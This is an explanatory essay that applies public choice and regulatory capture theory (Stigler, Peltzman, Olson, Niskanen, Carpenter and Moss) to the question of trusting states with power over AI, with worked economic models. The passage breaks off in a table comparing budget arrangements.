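# Public choice and regulatory capture arguments against trusting states with AI

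## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Public choice theory uses the tools of economics to study politics. It assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, as people do in markets. Economists developed it from the mid-twentieth century to explain voting, public spending and regulation, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use it to argue against giving governments much power over the technology. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws on it in a case against a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns lawmakers that their hurry to protect the public from AI may expose people to regulatory capture. Capture occurs when a regulated industry succeeds in turning rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own.

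Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Officials respond to the incentives of their own positions.
2. Those incentives favour well-organised companies, or the officials' own budgets, careers and power, more than they favour safety.
3. Therefore officials who receive power over AI will not reliably use it for safety.

Because of the word "reliably", the conclusion is compatible with honest officials and with many good decisions. It is only as strong as the second premise, which is about particular offices and has to be checked for each one. An official who expects to lose her job after an AI disaster, for example, has a selfish reason to prevent one. The conclusion also follows only if elections, courts and legislatures fail to correct the distortions that the incentives cause, a premise that people who make the argument often leave unstated.

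A state can hold power over AI by regulating private companies or by running or funding AI itself, as a buyer, investor or developer. As a regulator, it writes rules for AI companies, inspects them and perhaps decides which products they may release. The usual prediction is that a regulator will serve incumbents, the companies already established in a market. For example, an AI regulator might write a licensing rule that the largest developers already meet and that smaller rivals cannot afford, with little gain in safety. The best-known source of this prediction is George Stigler's 1971 model, in which industries acquire regulation for their own benefit.

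If a state runs AI itself, the predicted failure is that officials will serve themselves. Those who decide whether a system is safe enough may have promotions and budgets that depend on finishing it. William Niskanen's model, in which the heads of government agencies seek the largest budget they can get, lends some support to this prediction. The link between a state's role and the way it fails is loose, since a regulator can also hire staff to make itself more important, and a ministry that buys AI can favour its usual supplier. The distinction between roles still matters, because a finding that banks won over their supervisors is weak evidence about how a defence ministry would handle its own AI model.

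### Public interest and public choice

Public choice theorists were reacting against the older public interest theory of regulation. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) sets out and then criticises a version in which governments supply regulation because the public demands a remedy for inefficient or unfair market practices. Electricity and water are textbook cases. Their fixed costs are so high that it makes sense for one firm to supply them, and government steps in because that firm has no competitor to hold down its prices (Texas Politics, *Public Interest Theory and Market Failure*). The parallel argument for regulating AI is that a developer's mistakes could harm people who never bought its product, and the market does not make the developer pay for this risk.

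Posner traced the public interest theory of regulation to two assumptions, that markets work badly when left alone and that regulation costs almost nothing. He reasoned that if the theory were correct, regulation would appear mainly in industries with few competitors or with large effects on outsiders, but about fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Governments fixed prices and limited entry in trucking, airlines and taxi services, although few economists could find anything unusual about those markets that justified it. Posner also rejected the reply that agencies had good purposes but were poorly managed. He noted that railroads had supported the first Interstate Commerce Act, and that American Telephone and Telegraph had pressed for state regulation to end competition among telephone companies. He conceded that this evidence was not decisive, because other groups had supported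 the same laws.

Posner's deeper objection was that the theory lacks a mechanism. Economists can explain how self-interested buyers and sellers arrive at an efficient use of resources, but they have no comparable account of how a public view of the general good becomes legislation. A majority voting in its own interest would pass a policy that benefited 51 per cent of voters even if it harmed the other 49 per cent far more. Posner did consider ways around the problem, including Ronald Coase's suggestion that voters about to exploit their neighbours can hardly avoid seeing the moral question and may hold back.

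Public choice theorists replace separate models of motivation for politics and markets with one model for both. In the words of Econlib's *Public Choice*, people in politics and people in the market for steak, housing or cars "are the same human beings, after all." James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his part in founding the field, summed up the approach as "politics without romance", the title of Buchanan (2003). He argued that mid-century economists had compared actual markets with an idealised politics and assumed that political corrections would work perfectly.

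Michael Munger, a Duke University professor writing for Econlib, says public choice assumes that people have the same mixed motives in markets and in government, so the argument doesn't depend on officials being greedy. Their incentives differ, however. A shopper who chooses the wrong car bears the consequences, while a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study a tariff schedule or an agency's rules. A small industry may gain a great deal from a rule whose cost is spread over millions of consumers, none of whom loses enough to organise against it. Officials have no profits to consider, but they do have budgets, staff and jurisdictions to protect.

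Critics reply that people act differently when they choose for the public. Buchanan granted that this is partly true and that the economic model predicts less well in politics than in markets, but denied that ordinary incentives stop mattering in politics. Posner, himself a critic of the public interest theory, raised a more difficult point for the AI argument when he suggested that self-interest could make officials work well. The head of an agency must ask the legislature for money every year, and a reputation for economy and hard work helps. Junior staff who hope for private employment have a reason to work diligently, because they want to show that they are good at their jobs, although other writers treat that prospect as a temptation. The first premise of the argument can therefore be right while the second is wrong for a given agency. But Posner also thought that an agency might efficiently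 pursue bad goals that the legislature had set for it.

### What capture is, and what would prove it

Most accounts of capture involve a rent, meaning income above what competition would allow, which in these cases depends on a government decision. If a town caps the number of taxi licences, the firms that hold them can charge more than they could in an open market, and the extra income is their rent. Capture occurs if those firms lobby the council to keep the cap at passengers' expense and the council agrees.

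Regulatory capture is easier when a company knows much more than its regulator about costs and risks, a condition called information asymmetry. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this condition, along with fast innovation and concentrated resources, as strengthening the tendency toward capture, and gives AI as a prime example of all three. This is a good reason to look for capture in AI policy, but it does not establish that capture has occurred.

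The most careful statement of what would establish it comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a consistent or repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself." The diversion may lie in the law or in how officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture should then do three things:

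- State what the public interest is in the case, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken.
- Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted on it, with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The first requirement is hard to meet because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about whether a quick release or a slow one serves the public. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This gives analysts a firm standard where such a statute exists, but when officials act without one, analysts have to defend some other standard openly.

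Because of the remaining requirements, a policy that suits a company is not proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss take an example from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who wrote in 1992 about American limits on cotton dust in factories. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers, who would face the same expense. He may have been right, but the rule might also have survived through inertia, because the American system makes any law hard to change, or because the public wanted clean air in factories. Similarly, a large AI developer that endorses a safety rule it already follows may want to burden rivals, believe the rule is sensible, or both.

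Every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a researcher who searches for winners will find them. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, saw a danger that this would make claims of capture tautological. Evidence of motive is also weak proof of capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the commission it had created to eventually adopt the railroads' view. Writers have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected, not what the commission went on to do.

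Almost no case meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes until its abolition, comes closest, but even there they find it hard to establish that airlines caused the policy. They accept that their test may miss real capture. Companies seldom write down an intention to work against the public, and much of their contact with officials is private. Failing to prove capture therefore does not show that none took place, especially for AI, where the decisions are recent and many records are closed.

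Capture can remove rules as well as create them. Restaurant owners might, for example, persuade a city's hygiene inspectors to announce their visits in advance. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it fits most of recent decades' alarms about capture better than the taxi story does. An AI industry could harm safety this way without creating any barriers to entry. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat capture as a possible obstacle to making general-purpose AI safe, fair and transparent.

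The other refinement distinguishes weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than it would be with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the policy or replaced it completely. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, so capture counts as weak if the rules do some net good, even if officials act wholly in the industry's interest. Stigler expected strong capture nearly everywhere. In the closing chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter judge that view increasingly hard to reconcile with the facts, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. AI safety rules would resemble those newer fields more than the price and entry controls on which the early theorists based their case. Proof that AI companies had shaped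 a rule in their favor would support the claim that states are unreliable, but it would take proof of strong capture to show that the public would be better off without the rule.

### Comparing real institutions

Whether a flawed regulator is worth having depends on what would replace it. The economist Harold Demsetz made this point in a 1969 essay, and Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints the passage. An analyst who follows what Demsetz called the nirvana approach compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and concludes from any gap that the arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare real arrangements with one another. They could still use an ideal as a standard, provided they applied it to every arrangement they were comparing.

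He was criticizing an argument for state funding of research, a subject unusually close to present debates about public investment in AI. Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, should finance it. Arrow had not examined closely enough how such a body would behave. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares him to a figure-skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second without watching the second perform.

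Demsetz found two further mistakes in the same reasoning. The first was to ignore the cost of improvement. Some iron ore stays in the ground because extracting it costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Some risk from AI will likewise remain under any arrangement worth having, so its presence alone doesn't show that a company or a ministry is doing a bad job. The second was to assume that a new arrangement would make people behave better. Demsetz observed that public employees dislike risk as much as private ones do, and that politicians delay improvements to the postal service because they fear losing votes over layoffs. With AI, fear of blame could make officials careful about a dangerous model and equally reluctant to approve a useful one.

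Public choice writers have mostly used this rule against advocates of government, but it applies to them too. Someone who shows that officials serve incumbents, and concludes that AI companies should be left to govern themselves, has also chosen an alternative without examining it. Those companies have investors and competitors, and their incentives need the same scrutiny. Even people who believe in the rule can easily break it. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz himself, in an article on property rights published two years before the essay, analysed a single institution while purporting to compare several.

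The comparison is even harder for AI because several of the candidates exist only as proposals. Part of the evidence therefore comes from outside AI, in statistical studies of financial and technology regulators and in case histories from aviation, banking and nuclear power. The rest is directly about AI and consists of interviews, lobbying records, the conduct of governments that have regulated, bought or funded AI, and experiments on overseers' incentives.

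## Theory: how an industry can win over its regulator

A state can tax people, forbid them to trade and tell them what to charge, which no private company may lawfully do by itself. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler asked which industries would get to use these powers and what they would want from them. He answered that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He acknowledged exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them.

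Political scientists and historians had described subservient regulators before Stigler, and his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler added the kind of mechanism that Posner could not find in the public interest theory. Politicians need votes and money, and industries can provide both in exchange for favorable regulation.

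### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler listed four benefits that an industry may seek: cash subsidies, control over who enters the market, help against substitute products, and officially fixed prices. American airlines, for example, had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, and did not always have to carry mail to get them. A company can spend cash on anything, but cash subsidies also attract newcomers. If the government pays every oil refiner a subsidy, more companies will start refining oil, and the existing refiners will have to share the money.

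Stigler's main example was the American quotas on imported oil. He estimated that they cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The official justification was national defence, but Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have kept the profits from shutting out foreign oil. In his view, refiners wanted quotas because newcomers could have claimed a share of a cash payment but not of the quotas. An industry will prefer cash only if its output cannot easily expand.

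Control of entry keeps the gains with existing companies, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking carriers in operation fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 16,003 in 1967, although freight volume grew immensely and would-be carriers filed more than 80,000 new applications in those years.

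Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, and building unions have used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. Fixed prices help even an industry that has shut out new firms, because its existing firms can still undercut one another. For example, licensed trucking companies could keep adding trucks until competition drove rates down, so a licence was worth more when rates were officially fixed.

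Political favours have drawbacks for the companies that win them. Official procedures are slow and costly, and outsiders get a say. Small firms also have more influence in politics than in the market, so the biggest companies may not get the biggest share of the benefit even when the industry gets the rule it wants. Under the first oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 per cent.

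### Why small groups outbid large ones

Stigler assumed that a favour to an industry costs the rest of the community more than the industry gains. He drew on *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson to explain why industries often win such favours even though the losers have more votes.

Olson's starting point was that a favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million households to five firms. Each household loses $2, and each firm gains $20 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $10 million, any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Finding out that the rule exists would take a household more than $2 worth of time.

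Elections do little to correct this. Voters choose between candidates who hold positions on hundreds of questions, and cannot vote separately on oil quotas. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries gives each of them a strong reason to finance an opponent, and earns little gratitude from voters who never noticed the issue. Stigler thought industries obtained regulation in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can reward a lawyer in the legislature by hiring his firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor.

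He found some support for Olson's reasoning in the dates when American states began to license eleven occupations, among them barbers, lawyers and veterinarians. When he pooled the occupations, licensing came earlier in states where more of an occupation's members lived in large cities and could organise more easily. The occupation's share of the workforce, a rough measure of its votes, made no reliable difference. The results for single occupations were weak, as he admitted. Carrigan and Coglianese add that licensing may have arisen where customers most needed it, which could also have been in cities.

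Large groups do sometimes organise. AARP, founded as the American Association of Retired Persons, has about 38 million members, and the legal scholar Richard Epstein, in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), credits it with an important role in the passage of Medicare. Olson argued that a large association can recruit members by selling them useful services and then lobby as a sideline. He expected small groups to have the advantage, but not to win every time. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, are few and have a great deal at stake, so they are the kind of group Olson thought would organise easily. The people an unsafe model might harm are numerous, and most do not know that it might harm them.

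### The test on truck weights

Stigler's best-known evidence comes from road freight. By 1930 trucks had begun to take long-distance traffic from the railroads, and within a few years every state limited how much a truck could weigh. The limits varied widely. A four-wheel truck could weigh 33,600 pounds in New York but only 13,400 in Louisiana.

Stigler tried to predict each state's limit from three facts about it. Farmers who owned trucks would want high limits, so he counted the trucks on farms for every 1,000 agricultural workers. Railroads lost most of their business to trucks on short journeys, so he expected them to press for low limits in states where the average rail haul was short. The general public would worry about damage to roads, so he included the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. His equation was:

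weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks) + c × (length of rail haul) + d × (good roads)

All three estimates were positive, as he predicted. The table shows each as the change in the weight limit associated with a given difference between states.

| Difference between states | Four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | +3,360 lb | +4,370 lb |
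| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | +2,870 lb | +7,880 lb |
| 10 percentage points more good highway | +2,640 lb | +2,530 lb (not significant) |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 50% | 24% |

For four-wheel trucks, chance alone would rarely produce a pattern this strong, so the rules did vary with the interests of farmers and railroads, but it is much harder to say why. One of the three variables stood for the public interest from the start, because a legislature that cared only about its taxpayers would also have allowed heavier trucks where the roads could bear them. The 50 per cent is therefore the joint effect of lobbying and ordinary prudence.

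The railroad result, too, may have an explanation other than industry influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report Carpenter's suggestion that it may reflect population density, which Stigler did not include in his equation. In a thinly populated state, freight has to travel further, which makes rail hauls longer, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Legislators could therefore have produced the same pattern without any railroad lobbying.

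He also had no measure of what the railroads did to influence anyone. A detail he mentions in passing is stronger evidence on this point than his regression. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Concern for the road surface cannot explain this difference, but the rule still falls far short of the proof of intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require.

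### Why capture is usually partial

If an industry could simply buy its regulation, it would choose the price a monopolist would charge. The economist Sam Peltzman explained in 1976 why a politician would seldom agree to that price. In his model, the politician wants as much support as possible and gets it from both consumers and producers.

Write the politician's support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises and grows when profit rises. Profit itself depends on the price, so the politician raises the price until the support lost among consumers just balances the support gained from producers:

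∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = 0

Profit peaks at the monopoly price, where dπ/dp is zero, so a small price cut there costs the industry almost nothing. The cut still pleases consumers, so the politician always gains by making it. At the competitive price, the industry earns no profit above the normal return, and a small increase is worth a lot to it. If producers are grateful enough, the politician gains by allowing the increase and chooses a price between the two.

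Suppose, as an invented example of this trade, that a product costs $20 to make and buyers purchase 100 − p units at price p. Competition would hold the price at $20, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Suppose also that the politician gains one point of support for each dollar of industry profit and loses 40 points for each dollar added to the price. The best price for the politician is then $40, at which the industry earns $1,200. Lowering the price from $60 to $40 loses 400 points among producers but gains 800 among consumers. Raising it from $20 to $40 gains 1,200 points among producers but loses 800 among consumers.

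The industry gets three-quarters of the monopoly profit in both cases. If it would have been a monopoly without regulation, buyers pay $20 less because of the politician, which Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture. If it would have been competitive, buyers pay $20 more, which is strong capture. Evidence that an industry influenced a rule is not enough to tell weak capture from strong, because the difference depends on what the market would have done without the rule.

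Peltzman concluded that politicians have the most to gain from regulating industries that would otherwise be either clear monopolies or highly competitive. They have little support left to win in an industry whose price is already near the middle, between the competitive and monopoly levels. This helps explain why governments had regulated competitive industries such as taxis and trucking as well as a monopoly such as electricity.

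The outcome also depends on how strongly the public reacts. If the politician in the example lost only 10 points for each dollar added to the price, the chosen price would rise to $55. Buyers see a price every time they pay it, but a weak safety rule for AI may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. By Peltzman's reasoning, a politician would therefore lose less support over the rule than its danger warrants.

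### What a regulator can hide

In Peltzman's model, the politician knows the industry's costs, but regulators often have to find them out. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; final version 1991) builds a theory of capture on this problem. In the theory, an agency investigates a firm, such as an electricity monopoly, and reports to Congress, which sets the firm's payment but lacks the time and expertise to investigate for itself.

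The firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β depends on its technology and e is the effort that managers put into saving money. Congress sees the final cost but not β or e. A firm with good technology can therefore let its managers work less, so that its costs rise to those of a firm with poor technology, and collect the same payment. The effort its managers save is worth money to them, and this gain is a rent that comes from knowing more than Congress.

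The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm's technology is good. It can hide the proof by reporting that it found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. If it reports the proof, Congress cuts the payment and the firm loses its rent. A firm with poor technology has no rent to protect, so a firm will pay for silence only when the agency has learned something that would save public money.

Suppose the rent is worth $10 million. Hidden favours are inefficient, so giving an official $1 worth of benefit might cost the firm $2. The firm can then offer at most $5 million worth of benefit. Congress can match this with a $5 million reward for reporting the proof, but it has to raise the money through taxes, which do economic harm of their own.

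Congress can also reduce what a firm gains from the regulator's silence. It can promise to cover most of the costs of firms that seem to have poor technology, and press them less hard to economise. A firm with good technology then saves less effort by pretending its technology is poor, because Congress demands less effort from firms that seem to have poor technology. If the rent falls to $6 million, a reward of $3 million is enough. In exchange, Congress accepts more waste from firms whose technology really is poor. The best policy in the model combines a reward with weaker pressure on costs.

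No bribe takes place under this policy, because Congress has already made honesty more profitable for the regulator than taking one. The threat of capture still costs the public, which pays for both the reward and the waste. A researcher who looked only for corrupt payments would find none and might wrongly conclude that capture was not a problem. The firm with good technology also earns a smaller rent than it would if everyone knew its regulator was incorruptible.

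In Stigler's theory, industries win because they have the most to gain and the lowest costs of organising. Laffont and Tirole add that a group has more power if it benefits from concealment, because the only favour the agency can offer is to hide information from Congress. Customers who want more output at a lower price gain when Congress learns the truth, so they have no reason to pay the agency to hide it. Neighbours who dislike the firm's pollution may gain from concealment, because Congress orders less production when it knows less. In one version of the model, the firm's rent rises when these neighbours are better organised. The result can reverse if Congress can do without the firm. Congress may then refuse to buy from any firm with high costs, in which case the firm gains nothing by pretending to have poor technology.

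The model assumes that Congress wants what is best for society. Laffont and Tirole say this is clearly an oversimplification, which they made so they could study the agency first. The model also deals with a monopoly's costs, which is a fairly different problem from making a decision about safety.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) model a policymaker deciding whether to authorise a product. The product brings the company a gain G, but with probability q it is unsafe and does damage D to other people. They assume that D is larger than G, so an unsafe product does more harm than good, and that G is larger than qD, so the policymaker should approve a product if nothing more is known about it. An official who finds evidence of danger can therefore secure approval by hiding it.

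The company cannot sign a contract to reward a lenient official, so the official may doubt that the reward will come. Hiring lenient officials makes the reward credible, because later officials can see whom the company hires but would never learn of a secret bribe. They can work out that leniency leads to good jobs without an explicit offer. The revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates, can therefore support capture without leaving incriminating evidence. This works only if the company deals with the regulator repeatedly and cares enough about the future. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional rule to a complete ban on such moves. Under this rule, only officials who reported evidence of danger could later join the company.

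### When companies compete for the same favour

Companies in the same industry also compete with each other for government favours that only one of them can have, such as an exclusive licence. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that this competition is itself wasteful, because the people who spend time and money on it could have produced something useful instead. He later compared it to a lottery in which spending buys tickets.

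Suppose that n identical companies want a prize worth V, and that each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A company that spends x while its rivals together spend S can expect V × x/(x + S) − x. It keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × S/(x + S)² = 1

Because the companies are identical, S equals (n − 1)x. Each company then spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Four companies competing for a prize of $1 billion would spend $187.5 million each, or $750 million in all. Two companies would together spend half its value, and ten would spend 90 per cent of it.

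Anne Krueger named this behaviour "rent-seeking" in a 1974 article on import licences. If a government hands out licences according to the size of a factory, owners will build bigger factories than they need in order to qualify. Krueger estimated that the rents from import licences in Turkey came to about 15 per cent of national output in 1968.

Only part of the $750 million is waste in the economist's sense, because campaign contributions just transfer money, while lobbying uses up people's working time. Tullock was puzzled by how little companies seem to spend compared with the value of the favours they win. Free riding may explain part of the gap. If four AI companies all want the same safety rule weakened, each benefits no matter who pays for the campaign, so they may spend less than would serve their shared interest. Tullock's formula would better predict their spending if the four were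 competing for an exclusive government contract.

### Objections

Critics have objected to the words "as a rule" more than to anything else in Stigler's article. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls the claim false in his essay for ProMarket. One of his examples is a 2014 rule that car companies fought strenuously, which made them fit rear-view cameras at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Sunstein accepts that industries acquire some regulation, but thinks Stigler generalised from licensing and similar cases where the theory fits well.

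Carrigan and Coglianese are more forgiving, since Stigler also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want. But they think later events did not fit his theory. Stigler had said that incumbents obtain and keep controls on entry and prices, yet within about a decade the United States had removed much of this control in airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas. In ProMarket, Coglianese suggests that Stigler's article succeeded partly because of its timing. The share of Americans who trusted Washington to do right at least most of the time fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent a decade later.

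Peltzman came to think that Stigler had conflated the creation of a regulatory body with its later work. In a 2022 essay that Conversable Economist quotes, he writes that industries often resist the creation, as they did with the labour laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s, but usually play a prominent part in what the body does once it exists. Stigler also made little effort to distinguish legislators from agency staff, according to Carrigan and Coglianese. That distinction matters because an industry can lose in the legislature and then win back much of what it lost at the agency, after the public has stopped paying attention. An AI company's opposition to a bill is therefore poor evidence that the resulting agency will stay independent of the company.

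Peltzman had seen firsthand how hard it is to predict when a regulatory system will change. In 1970 and 1971, he recalls in ProMarket, he sat on a government committee that wanted more competition between railroads and trucks. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, stopped the plan. Ford told the committee that most districts had some truckers and a branch of their union, and that their lobbying had frightened many members. The railroads and their customers, who stood to gain, had hardly lobbied. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years all of it was law. The truckers still had as much to lose, but inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to cover a failed railroad's losses.

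Carpenter objected to the way Stigler inferred motives from results. Stigler wrote in 1975 that researchers should deduce a policy's real purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter built a mathematical model in which this inference fails. The regulator in his model is honest and learns from experience. It has seen many products from the older companies and few from the new ones, so it is less uncertain about the older companies and gives them more favourable decisions. Carpenter and his colleagues later found that this model fitted the American drug regulator's behaviour better than Stigler's did. Likewise, a regulator that approved an established company's AI model faster than a newcomer's might be repaying favours, or it might just have years of test results from the established company and none from the newcomer.

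Bad policy can also arise without any exchange of favours. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the same ProMarket collection, blames the European Union's slow purchase of COVID-19 vaccines on officials whose job was to get a low price and who gave too little thought to the harm delay would cause, though he admits he has no inside knowledge. Sunstein describes a subtler possibility, epistemic capture, in which officials sincerely believe something false or only partly true. He suggests looking at whom they learn from and what they would like to be true. Officials who learn about AI mostly from the companies that build it could come to share those companies' views without any threat or promise. Rewarding honest reporting would not help, because they would already be reporting what they believe.

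## Theory: how officials can serve themselves

Capture requires an industry that wants something from officials, but officials can also fail the public for reasons of their own. The best-known theory of how they do so comes from William Niskanen, an economist and former US Department of Defense analyst. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he worked out what happens if an agency head seeks the largest budget she can get.

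An official can want a larger budget without caring about money for its own sake. Niskanen thought that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all tend to grow with the budget, as Dollery and Hamburger (1995) explain in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*. In his model, the official's only constraint is that the budget must cover the cost of what she has promised to deliver.

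### The budget-maximizing agency

Suppose a legislature wants an agency to carry out Q safety inspections. The most it would pay for them is

B = aQ − bQ²

where a is roughly the value of the first inspection and b sets how quickly further inspections lose value. Each inspection costs c. If the legislature knew this cost, it would buy inspections until the next one was worth exactly what it cost:

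a − 2bQ = c, so Q = (a − c)/2b

In Niskanen's model, only the agency knows the cost. It offers a fixed number of inspections for a fixed total budget, and the legislature must take the offer or go without. The legislature will accept any offer that is worth its price, so the agency can charge the full value of the inspections. It then promises more and more of them until the budget only just covers the cost:

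aQ − bQ² = cQ, so Q = (a − c)/b

This is twice the efficient number. Suppose a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, in thousands of dollars. The efficient output is 20 inspections, which cost $1.2 million and are worth $1.6 million. The agency instead obtains $2.4 million and carries out 40. The second 20 inspections cost another $1.2 million but are worth only $800,000, so they use up the $400,000 surplus from the first 20. An auditor looking for theft or idle staff would find neither.

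If each inspection cost only $30,000, the agency would stop at 50, because the legislature would pay nothing for a fifty-first. The agency would receive $2.5 million, spend $1.5 million on inspections and have $1 million left over, which Niskanen called "fat".

### Spare money and interesting work

A large budget is not much use to an official who has to spend all of it on inspections. Friedman illustrates this in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* with two invented officials. Most people would rather be Bernie, who has $1 million and no duties, than Abe, who has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms.

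Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had published a similar criticism in 1974. In their version, officials value the discretionary budget, the difference between what an agency receives and the lowest cost of doing its work. Niskanen adopted the idea a year later. His former student Weimer recalls in an obituary that Niskanen had been troubled that the agencies in his model usually produced too much but did so without waste.

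The discretionary budget is aQ − bQ² − cQ, which is largest at the efficient output of 20. The revised model therefore predicts that an agency that cared only about this budget would carry out the right number of inspections but charge $1.6 million for $1.2 million of work. Civil service rules stop officials from pocketing the difference, so they take it as perks or an easier life, for example by not pressing their staff to work hard. They also have a reason to hide the difference, because a legislature that learned the true cost might cut the next budget.

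Other officials care most about the work itself. Niskanen later recognised that some are "zealots" for what their agency does, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency. Gailmard and Patty (2007) include such people in a model of how officials acquire expertise. Expertise takes effort to gain and is worth less outside government, so officials may not acquire it unless they expect to use it for policies they believe in. An AI regulator may therefore depend for its expertise on people with strong views about AI that the public may not share.

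The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy set out to refute the public choice account of bureaucracy but ended up with his own version of it. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), he complained that earlier writers had been vague about what officials want and had treated every agency as a hierarchy that delivers services. He pointed out that a bigger budget benefits everyone in an agency, junior staff most of all, while senior officials have to argue for it. He thought senior officials gain more from what he called bureau-shaping. They prefer interesting work close to political power to managing large routine operations, so they try to turn their agencies into small policy units and move the routine work elsewhere.

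Dunleavy also distinguished an agency's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from its programme budget, which also includes money it passes on to others. If a research council spends $10 million on its own operations and gives $990 million to universities, its officials gain little from a larger total budget. He therefore expected budget maximization mainly where the core budget makes up most of the programme budget, as it does in regulators and in agencies that deliver services themselves.

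### Legislatures that bargain back

Conybeare (1984) argues in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result depends heavily on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found this offer odd, because in practice the legislature makes the final decision on the budget. In their model, a legislative committee pays a flat price per unit and chooses how many units to buy. The agency can still lie about its costs, but if it wants a large budget, it may do better to tell the truth. If it quotes its true cost of $60,000 per inspection, the committee buys 20 inspections for $1.2 million. If it quotes $70,000, the committee buys 15 and the budget falls to $1.05 million.

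An agency is less certain to report its costs honestly when they are low. If an inspection costs $30,000 and the agency knows how much the committee values inspections, it can maximize its budget by quoting $50,000. The committee then buys 25 inspections instead of the efficient 35, so a budget-maximizing agency can leave the government too small. Miller and Moe show that the committee can prevent this by concealing how much it values inspections and making the agency state its costs first.

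Niskanen had defended his assumption by arguing that legislators who especially want a service join the committee that oversees it, then give their colleagues a yes-or-no vote on the budget. Miller and Moe found that this arrangement can reproduce his result. In their most extreme case, committee members value the first units twice as highly as the average legislator does, and output returns to 40 if they also let the agency see what the legislature will accept. Much of the fault then lies with how the legislature organises itself. A defence committee full of enthusiasts for military AI could have the same effect.

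Hiring a private company would not necessarily help. If each inspection really cost $60,000, a contractor with no competitors would charge $80,000, sell only 10 inspections and make a profit of $200,000. The table compares these arrangements at that cost.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Payment | True cost | Gain to legislature | Gain to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature knows the cost | 20 | $1.2m | $1.2m | $0.4m | 0 |
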